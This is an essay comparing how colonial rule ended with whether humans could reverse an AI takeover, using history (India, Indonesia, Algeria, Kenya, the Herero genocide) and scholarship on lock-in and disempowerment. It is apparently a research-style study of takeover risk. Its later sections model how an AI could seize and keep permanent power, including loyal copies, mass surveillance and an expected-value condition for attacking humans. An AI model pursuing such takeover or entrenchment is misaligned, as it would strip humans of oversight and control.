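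The Second World War changed what Britain got from India. Britain had agreed to pay for Indian troops who fought abroad, so by 1945 it owed about £1.3 billion to India, which had once been its debtor. Britain had also almost stopped sending new recruits to the Indian Civil Service. In July 1945, British voters elected a Labour government committed to Indian self-government.

Indians who had helped Britain rule began to waver in the winter of 1945–46. The British tried three officers of the Indian National Army, a force raised largely from Indian prisoners of war to fight beside Japan. Many Indians saw the officers as patriots, and the army's commander, Claude Auchinleck, cancelled their sentences of transportation for life. In February 1946 some 20,000 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied. Congress leaders helped persuade them to surrender, but British commanders could no longer be sure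 that Indian forces would put down another rising like that of 1942. That autumn the viceroy, Lord Wavell, advised London that Britain could not hold India beyond the spring of 1948.

In February 1947 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, announced that Britain would leave India by June 1948. Churchill attacked the timetable but had far too few votes to stop it. The last viceroy, Lord Mountbatten, brought the date forward to August 1947, when Britain divided the country into India and Pakistan. Hundreds of thousands, perhaps more than a million, died in the violence of partition.

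The loss of reliable local forces seems to have set the latest date by which Britain had to leave, and political decisions in London led it to leave earlier. Had Churchill won in 1945, he would probably have tried to stay longer, but it is hard to see which soldiers and officials he could have used. American pressure mattered in 1942 but had very little effect by 1947.

### Indonesia, 1945 to 1949

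The Dutch returned to a colony that Japan had ruled for more than three years, and they were willing to fight for it.

| Date | Event | Cause at work |
|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | Sukarno and Mohammad Hatta declare independence two days after Japan announces its surrender | War, nationalism |
| November 1945 | British and Indian troops, sent to disarm the Japanese, meet fierce resistance at Surabaya | Nationalism |
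| July 1947 | The Dutch seize plantations and ports, and the UN Security Council calls for a ceasefire | Metropolitan politics, outside pressure |
| September 1948 | The Indonesian republic crushes a communist revolt at Madiun | Outside pressure, as Washington warms to the republic |
| December 1948 | The Dutch capture the republic's capital and its leaders, and cabinets in two Dutch-sponsored states resign | Loss of local partners |
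| December 1948 to spring 1949 | The United States suspends aid meant for the Indies and warns that more is at risk | Outside pressure |
| December 1949 | The Netherlands transfers sovereignty | |

After attacking the Indonesian republic in December 1948, the Dutch held Sukarno, Hatta and every large city on Java, but a year later they had left. They had not lost a major battle, though guerrillas made the countryside unsafe. The attack drove away the friendly states they had been organizing into a federation as a counterweight to the republic. The Netherlands also depended on American money to rebuild after the German occupation. It received about $1 billion under the Marshall Plan, and members of the United States Senate wanted to cut off this aid. In January 1949 the Security Council called for a transfer of sovereignty by July 1950.

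Beliefs in the Netherlands changed late. Many Dutch people expected the loss of the Indies to ruin them, and most seem to have supported the military campaigns. Dutch governments were coalitions and needed a two-thirds majority in parliament for the constitutional change, which gave opponents of concession considerable leverage. Spruyt argues that this is why the Dutch fought while Britain negotiated. The loss did not ruin the Dutch, and their economy grew quickly in the 1950s.

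The United States supported the Indonesian republic partly on principle, but also because Madiun had convinced it that Sukarno and Hatta would resist communism, as Ho Chi Minh in Vietnam obviously would not. It was therefore willing to see authority pass to the Indonesian leaders.

### Conditions for reversal

These causes depended on four preconditions. Whether any of those preconditions could hold under advanced AI is a separate question.

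1. **A surviving population.** All six explanations require one. Germany killed most of the Herero of South West Africa between 1904 and 1908. When the territory became independent as Namibia in 1990, its largest group was the Ovambo, whose northern lands had mostly escaped German settlement and that war.
2. **A ruler who needed that population.** Local partners could withdraw, and strikes could hurt, only because the ruler wanted their labour, taxes or soldiers. Need could give leverage even in a settler colony. In 1966 Gurindji stockmen walked off a cattle station in northern Australia that relied on their work, and in 1975 the government returned part of their land.
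3. **Rivals outside the empire.** Japan could break Dutch rule, and the United States could threaten Dutch finances, because neither was under Dutch control. A single empire covering the whole world would have faced no such rivals.
4. **Rulers whose views could change.** Arguments about legitimacy needed listeners with power. Where the rulers would not listen, as in Portugal, other people on their own side had to be able to replace them.

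Colonial rulers sometimes killed people whose work they needed. The governor of South West Africa, Theodor Leutwein, objected to destroying the Herero partly because the colony wanted their labour and their skill with cattle. The German government let General Lothar von Trotha do it anyway, and the settlers later complained of a shortage of workers. Rulers may act against their own interest in this way out of anger, or because the people making the decision do not suffer the consequences.

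Colonial rule could end without all of the conditions holding. Japan badly needed Korean workers and soldiers in 1945, and its government showed no sign of giving up the colony. Japanese rule ended that year because the Allies had defeated Japan, and Koreans had little part in the decision. The United States and the Soviet Union then each occupied half the country, and by 1948 there were two Korean states.

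## Whether the weaker side had to catch up in arms and technology

At Omdurman in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with Maxim guns and modern rifles killed about 10,000 Sudanese soldiers in a morning and lost 48 men. If colonies became free only after they had closed such a gap in arms, we can infer little from their independence about cases where the gap stays open or widens. But if they were still far weaker when they became free, weakness alone does not make subjugation permanent.

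By the broadest measures, the weaker side never caught up. Angus Maddison estimated that output per person in Western Europe was five to six times Africa's in both 1913 and 1950, and more than eight times in 1973. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952, the same month it declared a state of emergency in Kenya. France tested its first in the Algerian desert in February 1960, during its war there. If catching up mattered, it must have been in a narrower sense, such as having enough rifles, explosives and organization to make a territory expensive to hold.

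### The spread of weapons and organization

Ethiopia is probably the best case for the view that arms decided colonial outcomes. Emperor Menelik II bought rifles and artillery from European suppliers, and in March 1896 his army of about 100,000 defeated an Italian force of some 17,000 at Adwa. Ethiopia then stayed independent for forty years. When Italy invaded again in 1935, it had bombers and mustard gas, and the Ethiopians had almost no defence against either. Their capital fell the following May. Colonial governments clearly worried about the spread of weapons, since in 1890 they agreed at Brussels to restrict the sale of modern rifles across most of tropical Africa.

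After 1945 they could no longer enforce such a rule. The Soviet Union, China and their allies gave automatic rifles, mines and explosives to movements they favoured. In Portuguese Guinea, the independence party PAIGC received shoulder-fired Soviet missiles in 1973 and shot down several Portuguese aircraft within weeks. Portugal had relied on aircraft to protect its garrisons and evacuate the wounded, and its pilots now flew less. Some of the officers who overthrew the government in Lisbon a year later had served in Guinea and thought the war there unwinnable.

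Rebels also learned from the armies they fought. Ahmed Ben Bella, a founder of Algeria's National Liberation Front (FLN), had won medals as a French soldier in Italy. The FLN divided Algeria into six military districts, raised much of its money from Algerian workers in France and broadcast to its supporters by radio. None of this required an industrial economy. Huth, Lichbach and Chang (2015) argue that material capability also matters in civil wars, where many scholars attribute rebel success to political programmes that win over civilians.

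What a weaker side needed varied from place to place. In *Power Over Peoples* (2010), the historian Daniel Headrick argues that superior technology brings results only in particular environments, and that the society under attack may respond in ways the attacker did not expect. One of his examples is Chile, where the weapons and methods Spain had used to conquer Mexico and Peru failed, partly because the Mapuche of southern Chile took up the horse and became formidable cavalry. They held most of their land against Spain for more than two centuries without matching its wealth or its ships. The independent republic of Chile conquered them in the second half of the nineteenth century.

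### Indochina, Algeria and Kenya

France lost Indochina on the battlefield. China had been supplying and training the Viet Minh, the communist-led independence movement in Vietnam, since 1950. In early 1954 the Viet Minh dragged howitzers into the hills around the French base at Dien Bien Phu, where French commanders had thought heavy artillery could not go. They also used anti-aircraft guns to cut off supplies from the air. Some 50,000 Viet Minh troops besieged a garrison that numbered about 15,000 over the course of the battle, and the garrison surrendered on 7 May after eight weeks. In July France agreed to leave the northern half of Vietnam.

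The Viet Minh had caught up with the French in arms only in the valley of Dien Bien Phu. They had no air force, and the garrison they defeated there was a small part of the French-led forces in Indochina, so France could have gone on fighting. The battle is evidence that a side without overall parity can sometimes win by being stronger at a single place and time.

The FLN never caught up with France in arms or technology, but France still left Algeria in 1962. At its peak in 1958, the FLN had perhaps 20,000 regular fighters inside Algeria, about one for every twenty French soldiers there. An electrified fence along the Tunisian border, finished in 1957, kept out most reinforcements, and French offensives in 1959 and 1960 broke up the larger units that remained.

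Mau Mau fighters in Kenya were weaker still. Many had only machetes or home-made guns. By the official count, government forces killed about 11,000 of them. The colonial government hanged more than 1,000 people and moved about a million Kikuyu, the group most rebels came from, into guarded villages. The rebels killed 32 European settlers. In March 1959, more than two years after the army had won, guards at the Hola detention camp beat eleven prisoners to death, and the scandal embarrassed the British government. Early in 1960, Britain accepted that Kenya would have an African majority in its legislature. Jomo Kenyatta, whom a colonial court had convicted of leading Mau Mau, became prime minister in June 1963, and Kenya became independent that December.

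In Algeria and Kenya, the weaker side lost most of the fighting, but the colonial power still left. Both cases are famous partly because this outcome is surprising, which is a reason to look at larger samples.

### Wars between unequal powers

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, examined wars between 1800 and 1998, mostly from the Correlates of War project, a standard dataset. He measured each side's power by multiplying its armed forces by its population, and halved the stronger side's figure because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. He kept only the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. The weaker side won nearly 30% of them.

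He left out the few wars in which the forces moved sharply towards parity between start and finish, so the 30% is direct evidence that a weaker side could win without catching up in numbers. It is much weaker evidence about technology, which his measure leaves out. In places his list even treats the less technologically advanced side as the stronger one. It records the Second Opium War of 1856–60, in which Britain and France beat China, as a defeat for the stronger side, which makes sense only if China, with its enormous population, was the stronger side. It codes Japan's victory over China in 1895 the same way.

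Arreguín-Toft explains the results by how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct approach aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one aims to destroy the will to fight. Guerrilla warfare is indirect, and so is the deliberate abuse of civilians, which he calls barbarism. When both sides took the same approach, the weaker one had no protection from the other's strength, and the stronger side won 76% of the time. When the approaches differed, the weaker side won 63% of the time. Wars in which the approaches differed lasted 4.9 years on average, against 2.7 when they matched, and he thinks the delay gave politicians and voters in the stronger country time to give up.

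In a later book with the same title, Arreguín-Toft gives the stronger side's record by half-century. The table below sets it beside the share of wars in which the approaches differed, which comes from the article and a slightly smaller sample. The last column is my calculation of how often the stronger side would have won if only that share had changed:

predicted wins = 76% × (share with the same approach) + 37% × (share with different approaches).

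| Period | Stronger side won | Approaches differed | Predicted wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 88.2% | 5.9% | 74% |
| 1850–99 | 79.5% | 10.1% | 72% |
| 1900–49 | 65.1% | 16.1% | 70% |
| 1950–99 | 48.8% | 22.2% | 67% |

The stronger side's success rate fell by 39 percentage points, and the change in strategies accounts for only about six of those points. Something else must have caused most of the decline, though strategy may well explain who won a particular war.

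Counting by war also hides how long a victory lasted. Spain's war in Peru from 1809 to 1816 counts as a win for the stronger side, but Spain lost Peru eight years later. France's three wars in Algeria between 1839 and 1872 also count as wins for the stronger side. Each entry is correct for the war it describes, but a colony that lost one rebellion could rebel again under better conditions, so the share of wars the stronger side won overstates the share of territories it kept.

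### Guerrilla wars since 1800

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage against the Machines*, studied 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, in which a non-state group used guerrilla tactics against a government. Each had at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 on each side. They coded outcomes politically, so a government won if it destroyed the insurgency or conceded nothing, drew if it met some of the rebels' demands, and lost if it met all or nearly all of them. On this coding the FLN won, however badly it did in the field. Great powers defeated 81% of insurgencies before the First World War and 40% afterwards. For other states the rate fell from 80% to 33%.

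Lyall and Wilson argue that armies became worse at fighting insurgents as they mechanized, which is almost the opposite of the idea that rebels caught up. Nineteenth-century armies took food and fodder from the people around them and so learned who was who. After 1917 armies increasingly relied on vehicles, fuel and spare parts shipped from home. They had fewer infantry, spent more time on isolated bases and could not tell insurgents from civilians, so they punished the wrong people and drove them to the rebels. Lyall and Wilson sorted armies since 1918 into four groups by number of soldiers per armoured vehicle. Going from the least to the most mechanized group cut a government's expected chance of victory by 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 89%.

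If mechanized armies struggle to identify their enemies, a wider technological gap could make the stronger side worse at holding territory. I would not rely heavily on this argument, because the interval around the estimate is wide and armies with many tanks differed from those with few in other ways. If the argument were right, I would also expect some relation between mechanization and the killing of civilians, but Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines*, found none for 1989–2016.

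Two other results bear more directly on decolonization. When rebels had both foreign aid and a refuge across a border, the government's chance of victory was 87% lower than when they had neither, the largest effect in the estimates for 1918–2005. The weaker side in such wars had often caught up, in a sense, by getting help from abroad, as the Viet Minh did from China. Being a foreign occupier had no measurable effect on the chance of victory before 1918 but cut it by 59% afterwards, which Lyall and Wilson interpret as an effect of nationalism.

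MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, challenges most of these explanations. He argues that neither how governments organized their forces nor how deadly and motivated the insurgents were caused the decline. His subtitle, "The Colonial Origins of Counterinsurgency Failure", suggests that he traces it to colonial rule instead. If he is right, better-armed rebels cannot be the main reason governments began to lose.

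The success rate may also have fallen because the mix of wars changed, even if no one kind of war became harder to win. Many of the nineteenth-century cases were conquests of small states that had to fight alone. After 1945 the colonial powers were defending established governments against movements that claimed to speak for whole countries, and other states recognized those claims. Arreguín-Toft allows that colonial wars may be a special case, but replies that whatever makes them special would then have to outweigh relative power. That seems to have happened after 1945, when powerful colonial rulers lost control of the politics.

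Lyall and Wilson say they have surely missed some insurgencies before 1900, especially those in which the government destroyed the rebels' whole society. They note that adding these cases would sharpen the contrast between the centuries, since the government won all of them. The missing cases also matter here because the weaker side never got another chance to fight.

### Unequal stakes and self-restraint

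In 1975 the political scientist Andrew Mack proposed that great powers lose small wars because they have less at stake. The weaker side is fighting for survival and the stronger side is not, so the stronger side's public or its rival elites eventually tire of the war. One can put the idea as a comparison. Let *v* be what a ruler gains each year from holding a territory, in money, security or prestige, and *c* the yearly cost of holding it. The ruler has a reason to leave once

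*c* > *v*.

This condition doesn't require parity in arms or technology. Rebels with better weapons raise *c*, but *c* was too high for France in Algeria even though France had an advantage of about twenty to one. A large lead in power lowers *c* only to the extent that the ruler is willing to use it. *c* would also be lower if the ruler's forces cost very little, as an AI system's might.

Mack thought the power gap itself determines *v*, so the greater the gap, the less the stronger side cares. Arreguín-Toft disputes this with the example of the Boer War of 1899–1902. Britain fought two tiny republics in southern Africa because it believed the sea route to India, and with it the empire, depended on the outcome. French governments likewise insisted for years that Algeria was part of France. A ruler can value a weak territory highly, and colonial rulers who did so usually fought longer.

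Guerrillas also depend on the enemy's restraint, because they leave their families, farms and towns in the enemy's hands. Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender after the British took Bloemfontein in March 1900, and Arreguín-Toft writes that faith in British civility decided them in favour of fighting on. The British burned farms and put civilians in camps, where as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died. At least 14,000 Black Africans died in separate camps. The Boers surrendered in 1902. In the Caucasus, Russia fought Muslim tribes from 1830 to 1859 and made little headway until its soldiers had cut down most of Chechnya's forests, depriving the fighters of cover. Arreguín-Toft argues that guerrillas are unlikely to defeat a strong power that ignores all restraint, partly because "there would be no one left to win for".

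He adds that brutality "invariably backfires" for a ruler who wants long-term political control. He bases this on wars since 1945. His main example is the torture French forces used to defeat the FLN in Algiers in 1957, which turned opinion in France against the war and hardened resistance in Algeria. The claim fits Algeria well, but it's too strong for earlier wars. Russia kept the lands it had conquered in the Caucasus, and Chechnya is still part of Russia.

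### The Herero and the Nama

In German South West Africa, the government for a time accepted almost no limit on its violence. The Herero, a cattle-herding people who had lost land and stock to settlers and traders, rebelled in January 1904 and killed more than 100 Germans. In August General Trotha attacked them at the Waterberg plateau with artillery and machine guns. Most of the Herero escaped eastward into the Omaheke desert, and German troops occupied the waterholes behind them. On 2 October Trotha ordered his troops to shoot every Herero man found in the colony, armed or not, and to drive out women and children by firing on them.

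The Nama, who lived further south, rose the same month. Like the FLN later, they avoided battle and fought in small groups that knew the country well. They were mounted and had good rifles, so the gap between individual fighters was quite narrow. Perhaps 2,000 Nama kept a much larger German force busy for about three years, at enormous expense to the treasury. A cost like that helped persuade France to leave Algeria and Indochina, but Germany stayed. It put its prisoners in camps, where a large share of them died, and confiscated nearly all Herero and Nama land.

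By common estimates, the number of Herero fell from about 80,000 before the war to 15,000 in 1911, and the number of Nama from about 20,000 to 10,000. These figures are uncertain, especially the prewar ones. German rule ended in 1915 because South African troops conquered the colony, and the survivors and their descendants lived under South African rule for another 75 years. Independence in 1990 didn't return most of what they had lost. In 2018, white farmers still owned about 70% of privately held farmland, according to Namibia's land statistics.

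Even in this case, Germany showed some restraint. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow objected to Trotha's order as unchristian, bad for the colony's economy and damaging to Germany's reputation, and Berlin withdrew it in December 1904. By then most of the deaths in the desert had already happened. Bülow's last two objections depended on the colony's need for African labour and on what other countries thought of Germany. A ruler without those concerns would have had little reason to withdraw the order.

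## Whether any of these ways out could work against advanced AI

An AI system that ruled humans might have no use for their labour and no foreign reputation to protect. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make the most detailed case that AI could make a government permanent, in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume that AGI is available, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any given human. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

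### The argument that AI rule could be permanent

Finnveden and colleagues name four reasons why governments have lost power or changed course, and explain how AI could remove each. Their examples are sovereign states, such as Nazi Germany, which fell after twelve years although its leaders claimed it would last a thousand. They do not discuss colonies, so the last column below is an addition to their argument.

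| Source of change | How AI could remove it | Nearest counterpart in decolonization |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | A world government would have no foreign powers outside it | Japan's conquests, American pressure |
| Ageing and death | AI systems do not age, and copies in many places protect them from accidents | New ministers and new voters in the metropole |
| New technology or social change that favours other values | One group could become too strong for any invention to help its rivals | The spread of rifles, radio and the idea of self-determination |
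| Internal rebellion | AI soldiers and officials would not defect, and everyone else would be too weak | Loss of local partners, mass nationalism |

The argument depends on there being a "dominant institution", an organization with uncontested military and economic power that can produce any number of loyal AI systems and tries to stay in control. It also depends on the goals of those systems staying fixed.

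The assumption of fixed goals is harder to defend. People's values change as they age, learn and respond to social pressure. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could avoid this by storing its goals as complete AI minds, with copies around the world, and starting a fresh copy whenever it faced a hard decision. It could also reset its working systems often and settle disputed questions by a vote among copies.

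Voting works very well against random errors. Suppose five copies of an AI each have a 1% chance of betraying the original goal in some decision, and their errors are independent. The vote goes wrong only if at least three err, which has a probability of about 10 × 0.01³, or 1 in 100,000. But if one persuasive argument would convert any copy that heard it, five copies are no safer than one. Finnveden and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out all drift of this kind. They reply that a cautious institution could keep its systems away from troublesome arguments and, in the extreme case, stop all philosophical and technological progress. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to.

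Permanence is a very demanding claim. Suppose AI rule has an even chance of lasting a million years and the same chance *h* of ending in each year. Then

exp(−1,000,000 × *h*) = 0.5,

which makes *h* about 1 in 1.4 million. The number of colonies fell by 0.3% a year between the world wars, when the empires looked most secure, and that is more than 4,000 times faster. Natural disasters alone put humans slightly over the limit of 1 in 1.4 million. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that such disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, or roughly one in a million each year. They answer that AI systems need no crops and could store enough energy to survive several years without sunlight. They also say that they are claiming such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build it.

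The argument applies less well to an AI takeover than to a human dictatorship equipped with AI. Finnveden and colleagues mainly consider people who can give AI systems the goals they want, and they decline to discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after AI had seized power from humans. If a system seized power, its makers would have failed to control its goals. To keep those goals in force, it would have to build successors that shared them, which is the problem its makers could not solve. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, suggests that early AGI systems might put off creating stronger ones for this reason. An AI that already controlled the world would find the problem easier, though, because it could work slowly and ban competitors.

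### Whether AI would still need people

Colonies became hard to hold when clerks, soldiers and taxpayers stopped cooperating. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish coups that a government's own supporters start or allow from revolts that succeed against those supporters. If AI systems did the work of the army, the police and the civil service, such coups could not happen.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply a similar point to societies that no AI has conquered. They argue that governments serve people largely because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Elections help too, but they think much of the protection comes from this dependence, which people overlook because it has always been there. Soldiers, for example, can refuse to fire, and officials can soften a harsh rule. They also point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue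 and have less reason to give their citizens a say. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position.

On this account nobody has to seize power. Companies and governments that keep people in charge fall behind those that do not, and human influence shrinks a little at a time. People might even live well. The paper draws one of its comparisons from colonial history. Many Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways more expressive than ever, helped by modern tools, but marginal within the states around them. Kulveit and colleagues fear the loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible", and say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping it. Making each AI system do what its owner wants would not be enough, since the owners would be the ones replacing people.

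Rentier states have a more mixed record than the argument implies. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil under the North Sea in 1969, and it has remained one. But its government still taxes its citizens heavily, so it never became independent of them in the way a state funded by AI could.

A more direct reply is that AI will go on needing people. Today's systems run on chips, electricity and buildings that human workers make and maintain. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an online summary of a paper by the legal scholar Peter Salib, gives an economic reason why such work could gain in value. When manufacturing became far more productive in the twentieth century, its goods became cheap and its share of the economy fell. Similarly, tasks that AI could not do might absorb a growing share of spending, and the people who did them might gain leverage. The summary also includes the objection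 that every task can be automated in the long run. People would lose their advantage once a machine could do the work for less than a person needs to live on.

Finnveden and colleagues quote prices that allow a rough guess at when that might happen. In 2022, eight high-end chips with about the computing power of a human brain, or more, rented for some $10 an hour. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. A person who lives on $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, and works ten hours must earn 30 cents an hour. The chips' rent would fall to that level around 2028 at the fast rate and around 2041 at the slow one. This ignores the robots that physical work would need and assumes software that can match a person on such a machine, so the real date could be a good deal later. Still, decades are short compared with the millions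 of years that the lock-in argument is about.

Wages may give little warning. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it can do all of them. Workers in that position would have the most leverage while their wages were rising, so they would feel the least need to use it.

### Whether people could revolt

Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution with a large enough advantage in power would defeat any rebellion. In their extreme case, the dominant institution assigns one loyal AI to watch each person. At the 2022 price this would have cost $87,600 per person a year, or about $720 trillion for 8.2 billion people, more than six times the world's annual output. After ten years of falling prices, the annual cost would be about $120 trillion at the slower rate of decline and $2.4 trillion at the faster one, so whether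 the institution could afford it depends on how quickly hardware improves. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that far less surveillance would be enough, because the institution would only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power or escaping into space.

Colonial rebels seldom matched their rulers in arms, but several won because holding the territory took more money and lives than it was worth to the ruler. This precedent offers less hope against advanced AI, because an AI army would have no conscripts whose parents could vote against the war. Guerrillas also relied on some restraint from their enemy, and AI systems might not show any.

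However, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that humans under attack would use any AI systems they still controlled. Those systems could make an attack risky even if they were weaker than the attacker.

A dominant institution might also be vulnerable at its centre. In assessing defence, Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a hack that a decentralized world could absorb might cause worldwide trouble in a centralized one. The closest colonial parallel may be the coup in Lisbon, which brought down Portugal's empire from its centre.

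### Whether rival powers would remain

Outside powers helped end Dutch rule in Indonesia, but a world government would have no outside powers to face. Finnveden and colleagues note one exception, alien civilizations, though on current models contact with them is probably billions of years away.

A world government run by AI would also leave no free countries to serve as examples. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that communist officials in the Soviet Union lost faith in their system partly because they could see people living better elsewhere. Ghana's independence may have encouraged its neighbours in a similar way. If AI ruled only some countries, the others could still serve as examples, though Kulveit and colleagues would expect any country that kept people in charge to lose out to its competitors.

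The best reply is that no single AI system may ever become dominant. Matthew Barnett, a writer on the economics of AI, argues this from comparable cases. Wealth among people, power among nations and revenue among companies are all very unequal, but one party rarely holds more than 80% of the total. He expects competing developers to produce AI systems with different goals, and doubts that even copies of the same system would automatically act as one. AI systems would presumably get better at cooperating over time, but Barnett thinks this would happen gradually, so people could see power concentrating and respond.

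People do not always respond to visible dangers, as the slow reaction to climate change shows. The reference classes are also questionable, because humans as a species hold far more than 80% of the power on Earth.

Rivalry between strong powers does not reliably free the weak, either. Germany's defeat in 1918 gave its colonies new foreign rulers. The Tlaxcalans, who had long fought the Aztecs, supplied many of the troops with which Cortés took the Aztec capital. They received privileges in return but lived under Spanish rule for the next three centuries. American pressure helped free Indonesia because Washington expected a friendly, anti-communist government there. Humans hoping for help from one AI system against another would need something to offer it, and Bales lists this among the open questions about alliances of AI systems.

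### Whether an AI ruler could change its mind

Campaigners against colonial rule needed listeners who could be persuaded or replaced. An AI with fixed goals could fully understand an argument against its rule and still not give up power.

An advanced AI would also never retire, though it is uncertain how much that matters even for human governments. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues also cite, suggests that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer. Portugal's wars in Africa support Sandberg, since António Salazar, the dictator who started them, lost power after a stroke in 1968 and his successor kept fighting.

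AI values may not be fixed, or may be kinder than the argument assumes. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that systems trained on human writing might absorb a slight concern for human welfare, much as most people would be reluctant to let a civilization of intelligent octopuses die out if they could save it easily and safely. Superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would also have no use for human labour, so it would lack the motive that led colonial rulers to exploit the conquered. The essay concludes that an AI with a little concern for humans and no reason for cruelty would probably let them survive in comfort on a small share of the available resources.

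This outcome resembles a generous protectorate more than independence. The essay expects it to be permanent, but it may be less stable than it looks. One critic argues that AI would let humans die out if it valued them slightly less and would share power if it valued them slightly more. Another points out that billionaires could cheaply do a great deal of good that they never do.

People could also design AI institutions to stay open to change. Finnveden and colleagues explain that an institution could resist every disturbance except a few kinds its founders had approved, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A government able to crush any revolution might still let the public change its policies by voting. Nobody knows whether AI systems that reasoned carefully about ethics would all reach similar conclusions whatever their starting values, but Finnveden and colleagues allow that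 they might. In that case, it would be impossible to lock in a bad goal without also banning that reasoning.

The ways out are also less independent of one another than a list suggests. Suppose that revolt, rivalry and a change of mind each had a 30% chance of ending AI rule. If they were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be

1 − 0.7³ = 66%.

Now suppose that none of them can work against a dominant institution, and that there is an even chance of one arising. Each way out must then have a 60% chance in the other half of cases to keep its average at 30%, and the chance that at least one works falls to

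0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) = 47%.

The more the ways out share a single point of failure, the less comfort there is in having several of them.

### Whether conquest would be worth it

Barnett also questions why an AI would want to conquer anyone. An AI able to take over the world could instead work within the law, trade and become very rich. War wastes resources and might fail, so compromise could be the better choice even for an AI that would probably win.

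A small model shows where the argument holds. Let *p* be the chance that the AI wins, *k* the share of the prize that the fighting destroys, and *s* the share the AI would end up with by peaceful means. An AI that cares only about its expected share does better by attacking if

*p* × (1 − *k*) > *s*.

If an AI has a 95% chance of winning a war that would destroy 5% of the prize, it can expect about 90% of the world's resources from fighting. It should attack if peace would give it 80%, and keep the peace if peace would give it 95%. Barnett stresses that human weakness makes a war easier to win but also means that humans would hold little worth taking and pose little threat.

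Critics reply that the prize may be much larger than the Earth. For a system that could eventually use the energy of whole stars, even a war that set it back fifty years would destroy almost none of the prize, so *k* would be close to zero. A system that expected to lose its lead might also attack early. And a party strong enough to ignore the law can stop obeying it when it no longer benefits from doing so.

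The East India Company gives some support to each side. It traded in India under the authority of Mughal emperors and local rulers for about 150 years, then began to rule after its victory at Plassey in 1757 gave it the upper hand in Bengal. But conquest proved expensive, and in 1773 the Company needed a government loan of well over £1 million to stay solvent. Legal agreements with a stronger party may hold only until the balance of power shifts, but a conqueror can also regret the cost.

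In AXRP's podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib argues that AI systems would have less reason to attack humans if they could make contracts, own property and sue. Barnett still put the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next fifty years at perhaps 10%, and thought it could be much higher in the very long run. His preferred outcome would also not restore human control. People would keep their legal rights and much of their wealth but become relatively powerless, and there would be no conquest to reverse.

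### Whether humans must lose what AI gains

Many accounts of takeover assume that humans will lose power if AI systems become powerful. Bales argues that this assumption confuses two meanings of "power". Power-to is the ability to achieve things, and power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. When one party gains power-over, another becomes subject to it, but a researcher who cures cancer gains power-to and can leave everyone else better off. The standard argument that AI systems will seek power is that money, technology and resources help with almost any goal. This argument concerns power-to, so it does not follow that humans would lose power.

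Two better arguments remain. An AI might use its abilities to gain power over humans, either to direct their work or to stop them from interfering. Or it might take so much land, energy and material that humans could not live well, even if it never gave them an order. Bales distinguishes three results: domination, in which AI controls people illegitimately; incapacitation, in which people can no longer build decent lives; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity has no influence over the direction of civilization. Colonial subjects could suffer these to different degrees. Under British rule, the emirs of northern Nigeria kept their courts and collected taxes, and daily life changed less for many of their subjects than for the Herero, but neither group had a say in how the empire ruling it was run.

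Bales says an AI would gain much from ruling people only if its abilities fell in a "Goldilocks zone". A system below the zone would be too weak to control humans. One above it could do all the work itself, and humans would pose little threat to it. Human subjection might therefore end once the AI became so capable that it no longer had any reason to rule. The colonial powers, by contrast, left because ruling had become too difficult or too costly.

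An AI that ignored humans might still have a use for their land, as settlers did. This depends on how much its goals require. A system built to advise on one share trade within the next minute has no use for more land, but one built to make as much money as possible, with no limit of time or scale, might always have a use for more. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will develop goals of the second kind. He also describes a milder outcome in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources and AI takes the rest of the galaxy. Humanity would then govern itself, with something like formal sovereignty over one planet, but would have no influence over nearly all of the galaxy.

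He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong under extreme assumptions about AI abilities and goals, and notably weaker otherwise. He finds the existing support for those assumptions speculative and considers the question unsettled.

### Extinction, speed and the lack of a metropole

Even a good reply on every point above would leave three differences between AI rule and colonial rule. The first is that AI might leave no one alive. Most colonized peoples survived, so most of them could benefit when conditions improved. If *x* is the chance that a takeover kills everyone, *c* the chance that the conditions for a reversal arise among survivors, and *r* the chance that they succeed once those conditions exist, then

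chance of recovery = (1 − *x*) × *c* × *r*.

The colonial record gives decent evidence that *r* was high, but even if survivors were certain to recover, an extinction risk *x* of 20% would limit the overall chance of recovery to 80%. Bales adds that losing influence could itself make extinction more likely, because people who care whether humanity survives would no longer control many decisions.

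The second difference is speed. Kwame Nkrumah was born in 1909, eight years after Britain annexed Asante, and was 47 when he led Ghana to independence. His movement could use schools, newspapers, trade unions and parties that had developed during those years. If AI systems ran a society at 100 times the human pace, the eighty years of colonial rule in sub-Saharan Africa would correspond to less than ten months, and a child born after such a takeover would still be a baby at the equivalent of 1960.

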